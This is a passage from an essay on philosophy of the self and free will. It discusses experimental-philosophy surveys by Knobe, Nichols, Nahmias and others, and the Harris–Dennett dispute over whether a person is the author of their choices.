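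On the *executive* conception, even a person's mental states are outside the self. Suppose John longs to be a famous guitarist but has terrible stage fright. The longing and the fear are both part of his situation, and John himself is whatever considers them and decides whether to go on stage. Knobe and Nichols compare this self to a president who hears from many advisers and can ignore them all. They find an early version among the Stoics and a clear one in Reid, who wrote, "I am not thought, I am not action, I am not feeling". Reid thought he was the thing that thinks, acts and feels.

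Which of these conceptions one holds greatly affects what science seems to threaten. If neurons cause John's decision, the bodily self still causes it, and so does the psychological self, as long as his beliefs and desires played their part. But if his longing and his fear together determine what he does, the executive self plays no part in the decision. Korsgaard similarly described deliberation as choosing between one's desires, but she treated this as a standpoint people have to take when they act, not as evidence of a separate chooser.

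Knobe and Nichols tested which conception of the self people use by asking them to rate their agreement with statements about what John caused, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree").

| What happens | Statement | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John blinks to signal to a friend | John caused his eye to blink | 5.5 |
| John blinks because he is startled and upset | John caused his eye to blink | 2.6 |
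| John's hand trembles because he thought about asking for a promotion | John's thoughts caused his hand to tremble | 5.8 |
| The same | John caused his hand to tremble | 3.8 |
| A nerve disease makes John's arm twitch, which knocks a glass off a table | John caused his arm to twitch | 2.0 |
| The same | John caused the loud noise | 4.8 |

The blinking study had 30 participants and the arm study had 40, all people spending time in a New York park. In the trembling-hand study, 41 philosophy students at the University of Arizona rated both statements. They mostly agreed that John's thoughts had made his hand tremble but were much less willing to say that John had made it tremble. Knobe and Nichols conclude that people don't think of John as the sum of his mental states.

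The answers about the arm are odder, because the twitch made the noise and it is hard to see how John could have caused the noise without causing the twitch. Knobe and Nichols explain this by proposing that people use all three conceptions of the self and switch between them. On their account, people count the nerves in John's arm as part of John when they consider the whole scene, with the table, the glass and the crash, but count only the chooser as John when they focus on a single movement or decision. Knobe and Nichols compare this to how people think about a company. Someone looking out over a city can point to some buildings as part of Microsoft, but someone studying the bricks and mortar of one building may find it strange to call them part of a corporation.

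They tested this proposal on 41 more students with a story about a bee that lands next to John, who is afraid of bees. In one version his hand withdraws and in the other it trembles. People agreed more that he caused his hand to move when it withdrew (6.10) than when it trembled (3.95). In other versions the movement also knocked over a glass of milk. Then it made little difference whether the hand withdrew (4.95) or trembled (5.48), and people tended to say he had caused the spill either way. (The chapter describes each student as getting one of the four versions, but its statistics treat each as having answered two.)

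### What "caused" suggests

Cossara (2012), in *Cognitive Science, Moral Responsibility and the Self*, thinks the word "cause" explains these answers without any change in what people count as the self. It sounds odd to say that a woman causes her heartbeat, or that she caused a cramp in her leg. When people say somebody caused a movement of her own body, they usually mean she made it voluntarily. The word doesn't imply this for events outside the body, since anyone can cause a glass to fall by accident. So John caused the noise even though he didn't "cause" his arm to twitch.

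This is a serious objection, because in both the arm study and the bee study the narrow question was always about John's body and the broad question about something outside it. We can't tell from the results whether people were responding to the width of the view or to this difference in how they use the verb. A better experiment would ask all participants the same question, whether John caused the milk to spill. Beforehand, some could read a detailed account of the thoughts and feelings that led up to the movement, and others an account of the whole party where it happened. If the self shrinks as attention narrows, those who read about his thoughts should agree less that he caused the spill.

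Cossara doesn't explain the trembling hand himself, but much the same explanation would work. "John caused his hand to tremble" suggests that he was faking it, whereas nobody supposes that his thoughts did it deliberately. Besides, the average for John was 3.8, close to the middle of the scale, which looks more like doubt about the sentence than a firm belief that his thoughts aren't part of him.

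A person can also cause something without owning it. As Cossara notes, people may say that John caused the noise without thinking he is to blame for it. The passenger on the lurching bus causes the stranger's pain without owning the action. Even if people use a larger self when they look at the whole scene, they may have a different one in mind when they hold somebody responsible.

The last study in the chapter is harder to explain by the meaning of "cause". In it, John's hand is next to a button that would stop a rat from getting electric shocks, but all his desires, urges and thoughts, conscious and unconscious, are against moving his hand. When asked whether it was still possible that he would move it, the 43 participants leaned towards yes, with an average of 4.85. For a computer whose software was all against moving its robotic hand, the average was only 2.48. Knobe and Nichols conclude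 that people picture a self that can overrule everything in the mind.

A more ordinary explanation is that people expect John to change his mind. Software stays as the programmer left it, but a man watching a rat suffer may feel sorry for it a second later. Some participants may even have doubted that he had no wish at all to stop the shocks. To rule this out, the researchers would have to specify in the story that none of his thoughts or desires will change before the moment has passed.

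Knobe and Nichols could have made a stronger case with more participants. Cova and colleagues organised 20 teams to repeat 40 studies in experimental philosophy, and between 71 and 78 per cent of the results held up, depending on the test, a much higher rate than in a similar project in psychology. But the median original study had 85 participants, about twice as many as any study in Knobe and Nichols's chapter, and the project sampled only journal articles, not handbook chapters like theirs.

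### Misreading determinism

Eddy Nahmias and his collaborators think determinism worries people much less than the 14 per cent suggests. *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) challenged the common claim that most people naturally find free will and determinism incompatible. In their best-known story, a supercomputer deduces from all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at six o'clock on a certain evening, and he does. Of the participants, 83 per cent still blamed him.

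Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, attribute the low figure for Universe A to a misunderstanding they call *bypassing*. People hear that the past completely causes an action and assume it does so without going through the person's mind. Participants tended to agree, for example, that what people in Universe A want has no effect on what they do. Determinism doesn't imply this, because earlier events can cause a customer to want tea, and her wanting it can still make her order it. Someone who thinks the customer's wishes made no difference has a good reason to say she wasn't responsible, but that answer doesn't show what they think about determinism.

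If Murray and Nahmias are right that people deny responsibility when they think something has left out the person's beliefs and desires, the surveys fit the psychological conception better than the executive one. People should then deny responsibility less often when they hear that beliefs and desires caused the action. There is some evidence for this. In 2007 Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran found people readier to hold someone responsible when thoughts and plans determined a decision than when brain chemistry did, and *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the study. But Knobe and Nichols cite unpublished work by Michael Pacer in which people still denied responsibility when a chain of cognitive processes produced the action.

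Knobe also asked 41 people about computers in Universe A. They tended to agree that people's beliefs and values have no effect on what people are caused to do (5.4), but not that a computer's programs and data have no effect (3.6). Another 40 people tended to agree that beliefs and values don't affect people's actions in Universe A (5.7), but not that emotions don't affect their facial expressions (3.5). If participants had misread "completely caused", they should have made the same mistake about computers and facial expressions.

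Knobe suggests that people think of reasons as guiding a choice without causing it. On this view, reasons can't do so in a universe where earlier events cause everything, so beliefs and values play no part in choices there, while fear still causes grimaces. The results are good evidence that people think of action as special. It is less clear that they believe in a separate chooser, and the averages for computers and faces were close enough to the middle of the scale to suggest that many people weren't sure.

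*Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe, 2025) reports a finding that fits the executive self better. People think that someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in, but not that she could crave it and resist. Giving in needs only the craving, whereas resisting seems to need someone to oppose it. But a desire to save money or eat less could also overcome the craving, in which case resisting would be as fully caused as giving in.

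People's answers may not express any settled view. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer gave each of 556 people one of seven stories that philosophers had used to describe determinism, then tested their understanding. The researchers counted 69 per cent as giving bypassing answers, and 82 per cent thought that the person in the story would act as he did no matter what. Yet 55 per cent thought he could have chosen differently even if everything before his choice had been exactly the same, which determinism rules out. About a third made all three mistakes, and fewer than 3 per cent made none.

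The mistakes mattered for what people said about freedom. Among those who accepted that the person could not have chosen otherwise given the same past, the average free will rating was 4.16 out of 7 without bypassing and 2.69 with it. Among those who thought he could have chosen otherwise, bypassing made no clear difference. In the group that read about Universe A, 51 per cent thought people there could be responsible. Murray and colleagues don't present this as a failed replication, since they changed the question and the scale. The original 14 per cent came from only about 20 students, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

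Some of the answers treated as mistakes may be reasonable. Agreeing that it is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank counted as bypassing, but a philosopher who understands determinism might also agree with that. Murray and colleagues point out that in earlier research, people who accepted this statement also tended to say that Jeremy's wishes had no effect. Some people may still have accepted it for a better reason.

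In an exchange under Knobe's article, Sam Murray argued that people who contradict themselves so badly have no concept of determinism. Knobe replied that they have conflicting intuitions, just as philosophers do, and that philosophers are unusual only in spending decades trying to resolve them. Both could be partly right, since people may have had no view about determinism until a researcher asked, and then drawn on two everyday ways of thinking about choice to answer.

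### Moral change and the true self

Other surveys ask what makes someone the same person over time. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols presented cases of people who had lost various mental capacities, for example through a brain injury. Participants thought that losing one's moral conscience did more to make someone a different person than losing one's memories, which Locke would have expected to matter most.

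In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives and partners of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Families of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often leaves people callous or dishonest, were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else. Moral change predicted this feeling, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. The respondents had lived with the changes they described, so their answers are harder to dismiss than answers about imaginary patients. But the study relied on their reports, and a husband may be quicker to call his wife a stranger if she has become cruel to him than if she can't remember the name of their street.

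They also probably weren't talking about numerical identity. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom have objected that people in such studies use "the same person" to mean a similar person. The husband may say that she isn't the woman he married, but he doesn't think his wife has died. His remark may still be relevant to ownership. If she insults him and he thinks "that's the illness, not her", he is refusing to treat the insult as her own.

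Similarity can't be the whole explanation either. In 2015 Kevin Tobia found that people were more likely to say a man was no longer the same person if he had changed from kind to cruel than if he had changed from cruel to kind. But the kind man and the cruel man are equally similar in either order. People seem to think that becoming cruel takes a man away from what he really is, and that becoming kind brings him closer to it.

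Several other studies suggest that people believe in a "true self" and think it is good. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe (2014) described a man who feels attracted to other men but believes that acting on the attraction would be wrong. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction belonged to his true self. Both groups read the same description of his mind, so their different answers must have come partly from their own views about what is good.

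This finding should make philosophers more careful with cases like Huck's. Readers who see his sympathy for Jim as the real Huck, and his conscience as only something Missouri put there, may do so because they approve of the sympathy. A slaveholder reading the novel might have approved of the conscience instead and called that the real Huck. The finding weakens the use of the case as evidence about which motive was most deeply his, though it doesn't affect the claim that Huck deserves credit for responding to a good reason.

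### Philosophers' answers and what surveys can settle

Philosophers don't agree either. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 44 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity, 19 per cent a biological view, and 15 per cent the view that identity is a further fact beyond body and mind. Forty per cent thought that the traveller in Parfit's teletransporter dies, and 35 per cent that he survives. So some philosophers who favour a psychological view probably think, like defenders of its narrowest version, that the brain has to survive too. On free will, 59 per cent were compatibilists, 19 per cent believed in a free will that determinism would rule out, and 11 per cent thought there is no free will.

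Surveys of philosophers or the public can't settle whether a person is an organism. Even if most people leave John's pancreas out when they think about his decisions, it is still part of the animal in his chair, and animalists still have their argument that this animal is John. Olson already holds that most people are wrong about who wakes up after a cerebrum transplant. Surveys can still show that people don't all share an intuition that a philosopher assumed was universal, or that the intuition comes from something irrelevant, such as approval of the motive.

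What people think matters more for accountability, because people partly decide what holding each other responsible requires. If nearly everyone thought it unfair to blame a woman for what she did before her dementia, that would be some reason to change how courts treat her. But a widespread practice can be unjust or rest on a false belief about the mind. Cossara makes a related point against Knobe and Nichols, who think the worry about cognitive science is more than a confusion because it comes from a stable part of how people think. Many stable habits of thought mislead people, as when gamblers expect a run of reds to make black more likely.

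Cossara thinks it is a confusion to conclude that there is no agent because the agent doesn't appear in cognitive science's explanations. A chemist can describe a banknote fully without mentioning its value, but the note can still be spent. This is a fair reply to anyone who worries merely because the diagrams have no box marked "John". It is less help to someone who believes that the chooser must be able to overrule every desire and thought in John's mind, since a complete account of how those produced his decision would leave such a chooser nothing to do. This is why Dennett warns against shrinking the self.

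The two men in the quarrel could easily disagree in this way. The former friend looks back over twenty years and says, "You ended it." The man goes through the evening remark by remark, finds irritation behind one and wounded pride behind another, and says he never chose to end anything. If Knobe and Nichols are right, the friend counts the pride as part of the man, while the man counts it as something he had to contend with. But the man could study the evening just as closely and still accept that the pride was his.

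## Harris and Dennett on how much of a person chooses (from 2012)

The writer Sam Harris, who trained as a neuroscientist, thinks that people who look closely at how their choices come about will find nobody making them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote a long, critical review of Harris's short book *Free Will* (2012), and Harris published an irritated reply. They agree about nearly all the science, but disagree mainly over how much of what goes on in a person counts as that person choosing.

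### The conscious witness

One morning Harris drank coffee instead of tea. He wanted coffee more and was free to have it, but he had no idea why he wanted it more that day. He writes that events in his brain made the choice, and that he, as "the conscious witness", could neither inspect nor influence them. A sudden impulse to switch to tea would have had unconscious causes too.

Harris cites Libet's experiments, but he relies mostly on what people can notice for themselves. In a podcast he asks listeners to think of a film. A few titles come to mind and the listener picks one. She may know *The Wizard of Oz*, but if it didn't occur to her she couldn't have picked it, and she had no say in which titles occurred to her. Harris thinks this is as free as a choice ever gets. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Sam Harris* (2021), he concludes that there isn't even an illusion of free will, because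 people who pay attention find no experience of it.

Harris thinks consciousness has some use. Information Philosopher's *Sam Harris* reprints a passage in which he says that he might shift in his seat without noticing, but couldn't decide to see a physical therapist about his back without feeling the pain and thinking about it. Still, he says he didn't create the pain or the thoughts, which "simply arise unauthored and yet author our actions". He thinks having a soul wouldn't change this, because its unconscious workings would be as hidden from him as his brain's.

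Compatibilists like Dennett answer that the unconscious causes of Harris's choices are part of him too. Harris calls this a "bait and switch". He says that people feel identical to a certain channel of information in their conscious minds, and that Dennett replaces this with everything that happens in their bodies. He compares it to telling people that they are made of stardust. They are, but they don't feel like stardust, and the fact doesn't affect how they blame one another or run their courts.

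Harris's strongest example is the production of red blood cells. The Dish's *Fighting Over Free Will* (2011) quotes an early version, in which he points out that organs other than the brain also make unconscious "decisions". A woman's body is producing red blood cells now, but she doesn't feel responsible for that. If her body stopped, she would be the "victim" of the change, not its author. Maden's *Why You Probably Don't Have Free Will* (2019) quotes the conclusion from Harris's book that holding people responsible for "everything that goes on inside your skin" has nothing to do with the feelings that make free will a problem.

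### Making oneself small

Dennett had been warning against this sort of argument for decades. In an interview for Susan Blackmore's *Conversations on Consciousness* (2005), he said that "if you make yourself really small you can externalize virtually everything". In his example, a woman raises her arm and imagines that some part of her brain gave the order and the arm obeyed. When she wonders why she raised it, she imagines getting the answer from a store of reasons elsewhere in her head. She doesn't quite count that store as herself either, so her idea of herself keeps shrinking until it is a point with all the machinery outside it.

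At each step, the woman excludes something from herself only because she can think of it as a separate part. She could do that with any part of her mind, including the witness, so this method can't tell her where her self ends. This is a better argument for a large self than the poor one that a small self would be depressing.

In his review, *Reflections on "Free Will"*, Dennett (2014) finds the same shrinking in Harris's claim that he, as the conscious witness, no more initiates events in his prefrontal cortex than he causes his heart to beat. Dennett answers, "His prefrontal cortex is part of the I in question." He suggests replacing "the conscious witness" with "my brain", so that the claim becomes that Harris's brain can't initiate events in his prefrontal cortex, which is obviously false.

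Dennett also thinks that Harris looks for control at the wrong moment. Once a fast serve is on its way, a tennis player can't influence the unconscious machinery that determines whether she returns it with a lob or a hard backhand. Her stroke is still voluntary because she controls it indirectly, through years of practice and perhaps a decision between games to lob more often against this opponent. Harris couldn't reach the events in his brain at the moment they made him want coffee, but he could have influenced them earlier, say by reminding himself how badly he had slept. One choice can alter the unconscious settings that produce later choices.

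Harris had partly anticipated this. He says someone can clear the house of sweets to avoid eating any that evening, but can't know why she managed it today and not yesterday. Dennett replies that she often can. Perhaps she saw the dentist that morning. Harris could then ask why the dentist's warning moved her this time when the last one didn't, and eventually she would have no answer. But she doesn't need a complete explanation of herself to be in control of what she eats. Dennett thinks a driver is as much in control as anyone could be, even though she doesn't know exactly what she will do at the next hazard.

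### Atlantis

Harris often objects that compatibilists defend a different kind of free will from the one people think they have. Survey evidence on what people think is mixed, but Dennett doesn't believe clearer evidence would settle much. When people learned that the sun doesn't go round the earth, they corrected their idea of the sun rather than deciding it didn't exist. Dennett wants to correct the popular picture of the self in the same way. Harris also thinks that picture is incoherent, so Dennett can't see why Harris should object to replacing it.

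Harris (2014), in *The Marionette's Lament*, replies that free will is like the belief that the sun circles the earth, which people gave up, and not like the sun itself. He imagines a world in which nearly everyone believes in Atlantis and compatibilists comfort them by saying that Atlantis is real and is Sicily. Sicily is worth studying, but it isn't an advanced civilisation that vanished under the sea, which was what fascinated people about Atlantis.

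Harris had made a similar comparison two years earlier, in *Free Will and "Free Will"* (2012). Only a small region in the middle of a person's vision is sharp, and each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. Anyone can discover this with a pencil and paper, yet most people have the impression that they see everything in front of them clearly and all at once. He thinks the sense of free will also disappears under inspection, and that it would be silly to save either impression by changing what the words mean.

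Harris's more serious reply distinguishes two ways of thinking about oneself. If someone asks an educated woman what she is, she will probably say that her whole brain is involved, and Harris agrees. But that is a third-person account, whereas her feeling that she is the source of her thoughts is first-person. He thinks this feeling becomes harder to sustain once she realises that her thoughts had causes she couldn't see, feel or anticipate. He says it isn't enough for her to say that these causes are "also me".

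This is a fair point about the feeling if she felt that her thoughts had no causes, but it isn't clear that she did. A woman who orders tea doesn't notice what made her want it, which is different from noticing that nothing made her want it.

Using the witness as the standard also raises a problem, because Harris says in the same reply that he regards the conventional sense of self as an illusion. If he is right, the woman is mistaken in thinking she is the witness, so learning that the witness didn't choose the tea wouldn't show that she didn't.

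### What the blood cells show

Harris's example of red blood cells refutes the view that a person does everything that happens inside their body. Answering him with "it's all me" is not enough, because that is as true of a kidney stone as it is of a decision.

But Harris needs the stronger conclusion that the woman who chooses isn't the organism that makes the blood. This doesn't follow, since an organism can do some things, such as bidding for a clock, and merely undergo others, such as its heartbeat. She could be the victim of her own bone marrow and still be that organism, just as people can be the victims of their own gambling and still be the gamblers.

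Consciousness is also a poor way to tell actions from other events. A man with hiccups is aware of them, but they aren't something he does. Returning a serve is something a tennis player does, even though her stroke begins before she could have thought about it.

A better test is whether a good reason could have made a difference. In Dennett's example from bridge, a player thoughtlessly wins a trick with his ace when he should have played the six. The six never occurred to him, so Harris would say he wasn't free to play it. Dennett compares him with a mechanical doll that always plays its highest card. In slightly different circumstances, the player might have seen why the six was better and played it, but the doll would still have played the ace.

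Harris grants that people have general abilities of this kind and that these matter when we decide whom to criticise. But he insists that the player could not have played the six that time if the universe had been exactly as it was. Dennett agrees, but thinks this is irrelevant to what the player is able to do. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour can do 80, though not with the accelerator exactly where it is. The general ability does seem to be what matters in deciding whose mistake the ace was. The player made a mistake because he was capable of seeing a better card. It would be odd to call the doll careless, since it had no such ability.

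Marrow is sensitive to some things too. When a climber goes to high altitude, the shortage of oxygen causes her kidneys to release a hormone that makes her marrow produce more red cells, and the shortage is a good reason to have more of them. But hardly anything else she knows affects her marrow. If a doctor tells her that thicker blood could give her a clot, she may turn back, but her marrow will keep producing the extra cells. She may also turn back because her son has phoned to say that he is getting married on Saturday. The test therefore has to be sensitivity to many kinds of reasons, including ones nobody could have prepared her for, not just to a single trigger.

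Now suppose a cyclist sleeps in a low-oxygen tent for weeks to raise her red cell count before a race. Her marrow works just as the climber's did, and she is no more aware of it. But this time she raised the count herself, and her rivals might call it cheating. It is her doing because it came about through her response to a reason, even though she can't feel or command her marrow.

A person can pass this test and still have a complaint, for instance if a hypnotist has tampered with what strikes her as a reason. Harris jokes that compatibilists think a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) agrees, and adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from people who would like to pull them. Sunlight on a ripe apple may cause someone to reach for it, but it doesn't control her because, unlike a manipulator, it has no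 plans for her.

The test can also help with the man who ended a friendship without knowing that he had decided to. Suppose the friend had mentioned halfway through the evening that his wife was seriously ill. If the man would have softened, his resolve responded to reasons, and it looks like part of how he dealt with his friend. If he would have become sharper no matter what he heard, it looks more like the marrow. After so many years, the friend might have a fair idea which was true.

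### Deliberation as the chooser

Some people who agree with Dennett locate the chooser in the process of deliberating. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats a person as part of physics. When a woman weighs up two jobs, her weighing is part of how physics produces her decision, so she couldn't determine what she did next unless physics determined it too. He suggests that determinism frightens people because they picture physics and themselves as rival causes of the future, and so assume they can't determine anything that physics determines.

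*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* applies this idea to the exercise with the films by listing the steps:

1. Set a goal, which here is to name a film.
2. Prompt memory for titles, perhaps with a hint such as "films for Halloween".
3. Wait for some titles to appear.
4. Imagine giving each as an answer, and see how good it seems.
5. Settle on one, or go back for more.

Harris is right that the titles appear unbidden at the third step. But a warning that everyone will laugh at *My Little Pony* may change the answer, because it affects the fourth step. According to the essay, the person choosing is the process, including its unconscious parts, rather than a separate "I" who carries out the steps.

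Harris could say that every step still comes from causes the chooser never sees. But he also says that unauthored thoughts "author our actions". Dennett asks why a whole person can't cause and shape an action if a thought that nobody authored can. In *Defining free will away*, Nahmias (2012) thinks Harris's underlying worry is that if our brains do something, we don't. He replies that conscious planning can affect what people do even if it has earlier causes.

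If a person were literally her deliberation, she would exist only while deliberating. Choosing a film takes ten seconds, but a person has to last long enough to repay a loan. The claim would also exclude an automatic "thank you" from her choices, although Dennett counts it as a free action because the speaker would have overridden the habit if she had had a reason to. So it seems better to say that deliberating is one way a person chooses.

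In the preface to *Physics and Free Will* (2014), the philosopher Jenann Ismael complains that most books on the subject begin by announcing that, according to physics, fundamental laws determine our actions, perhaps with some randomness added. She argues that physics does not show that we are unfree. In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), she distinguishes systems that only organise themselves from systems that also govern themselves. A flock of starlings, for example, organises itself by each bird responding to its neighbours, and nothing in the flock keeps track of where the flock is going. A person governs herself by combining information from her senses and memory into one view of her situation, which includes herself, and using it to decide what to do.

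The whole system does the governing, so this doesn't require a governor inside the person. Governing also connects one deliberation with the next. When a woman works out how to repay a loan, she relies on a record of her life that includes having borrowed the money. Parfit counts such memories and intentions among the connections that make up a person, and Ismael explains what they are useful for.

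It gives a less generous answer about the quarrel than Dennett's does. The man's resolve to end the friendship was never part of how he saw his own situation, so he couldn't take it into account. In that respect he was more like the flock, moving in a definite direction without tracking it. He still had the general ability to govern himself, and Ismael could say that he failed to use it well that evening.

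### No one makes himself

*Contra Sam Harris on Free Will* distinguishes two kinds of authorship. A woman has *proximate authorship* of an action if her own deliberation was its immediate cause. She would have *ultimate authorship* only if the chain of causes led back to her and stopped there. Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), argues that nobody could have the responsibility that would go with ultimate authorship. In outline:

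1. When a woman acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for the action, she must be ultimately responsible for being like that.
3. For this, she must have chosen to be like that, and she must have chosen according to preferences she already had.
4. She must then be ultimately responsible for those preferences, which requires a still earlier choice, and so on.
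5. Nobody can have made an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

The argument doesn't depend on determinism. If some of her preferences had arisen by chance, she wouldn't have chosen those either. It is also compatible with people changing themselves. The essay's example is learning to like broccoli by eating it often and telling oneself it is delicious. Someone who does this changes his tastes, but he does it because he wants a healthier diet, and he probably didn't choose to want that.

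Counting more of a person as part of the self doesn't mean she chose it. Dennett can add a woman's prefrontal cortex and unconscious motives to the witness, and an animalist can add her bone marrow, but she didn't create any of these. The organism grew from an egg that it had no part in fertilising. If she is a causal process, something else started it. Harris says in To the Best of Our Knowledge's *There is No Free Will* that "no one has made himself". He asks us to imagine the first bit of self-control to appear in a four-year-old. Earlier causes determine when it appears and how strong it is.

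Dennett accepts this but asks why it should matter, since only a God could be the cause of himself and it is no failing in people that they aren't. He thinks they can still be partly responsible for their characters, because they can look after and improve the abilities they were lucky enough to start with. The New Atlantis' *How Can I Possibly Be Free?* similarly calls people "self-developing". Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, rejects the idea that people have free will over the sort of person they turned out to be. He is right if he means that they didn't make themselves from scratch. Although a child who practises the piano every day does the practising herself, she didn't give herself the patience for it.

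The better compatibilist reply is that a person can own an action without having created herself. Nobody thinks a novelist must have invented her language or chosen her imagination to be the author of her book. Harris says that his decision to write *Free Will* was the primary cause of its existence, and Dennett points out that Harris put his name on the cover. A mother's love for her daughter is hers even though she never chose it, and if she gives up a job because of it, that decision is hers too.

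Without the word "ultimately", the second step of Strawson's argument would be that people are responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for what they are like. We don't assume this in ordinary life. We can blame a man for lying to his sister without first finding out how he became dishonest.

Harris would object that we often do change our minds once we find out. If a murderer turns out to have a brain tumour, we stop seeing him as a monster, and Harris thinks that fully understanding anyone's brain would excuse them in the same way. Nahmias replies that this ignores the difference between a brain that works normally and one that doesn't. A tumour excuses the man if it damaged his ability to recognise and act on reasons. If it caused only headaches, it wouldn't excuse the murder, even though it was a physical event in his brain that he didn't choose.

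Strawson's argument is much stronger against some kinds of punishment. He has in mind the sort of responsibility that could make it just to send people to heaven or hell. Locke designed his account of the person for a Judgment Day on which God does something like that. If Strawson is right, eternal torment would be hard to defend. Harris similarly thinks it isn't rational to hate a psychopath once we understand how he became one, though we may still have to lock him up. That seems right if hatred means wanting him to suffer for its own sake.

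*Book Review*, an online essay on Harris's book, concludes that he and Dennett agree on every objective matter and dispute only a definition. They do largely agree about the facts of the brain, but they disagree about blame. Harris says that holding people responsible for past actions makes sense only because of its effects on the future. He admits that this leads to a paradox. If Tiger Woods misses a three-foot putt, we are especially tempted to say that he should have made it, but he has less to gain than an ordinary golfer from being told to try harder.

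The paradox arises because Harris treats blame as a way to improve someone's future conduct, which isn't what a person wants from a dying man when they want an apology. Dennett also defends punishment by its good effects, but he compares it with the rules of a sport, under which it still matters what someone did. Football may have red cards because they make for a better game, but the referee still has to find out who committed the foul. A player can have committed it even if he didn't choose to have a bad temper.
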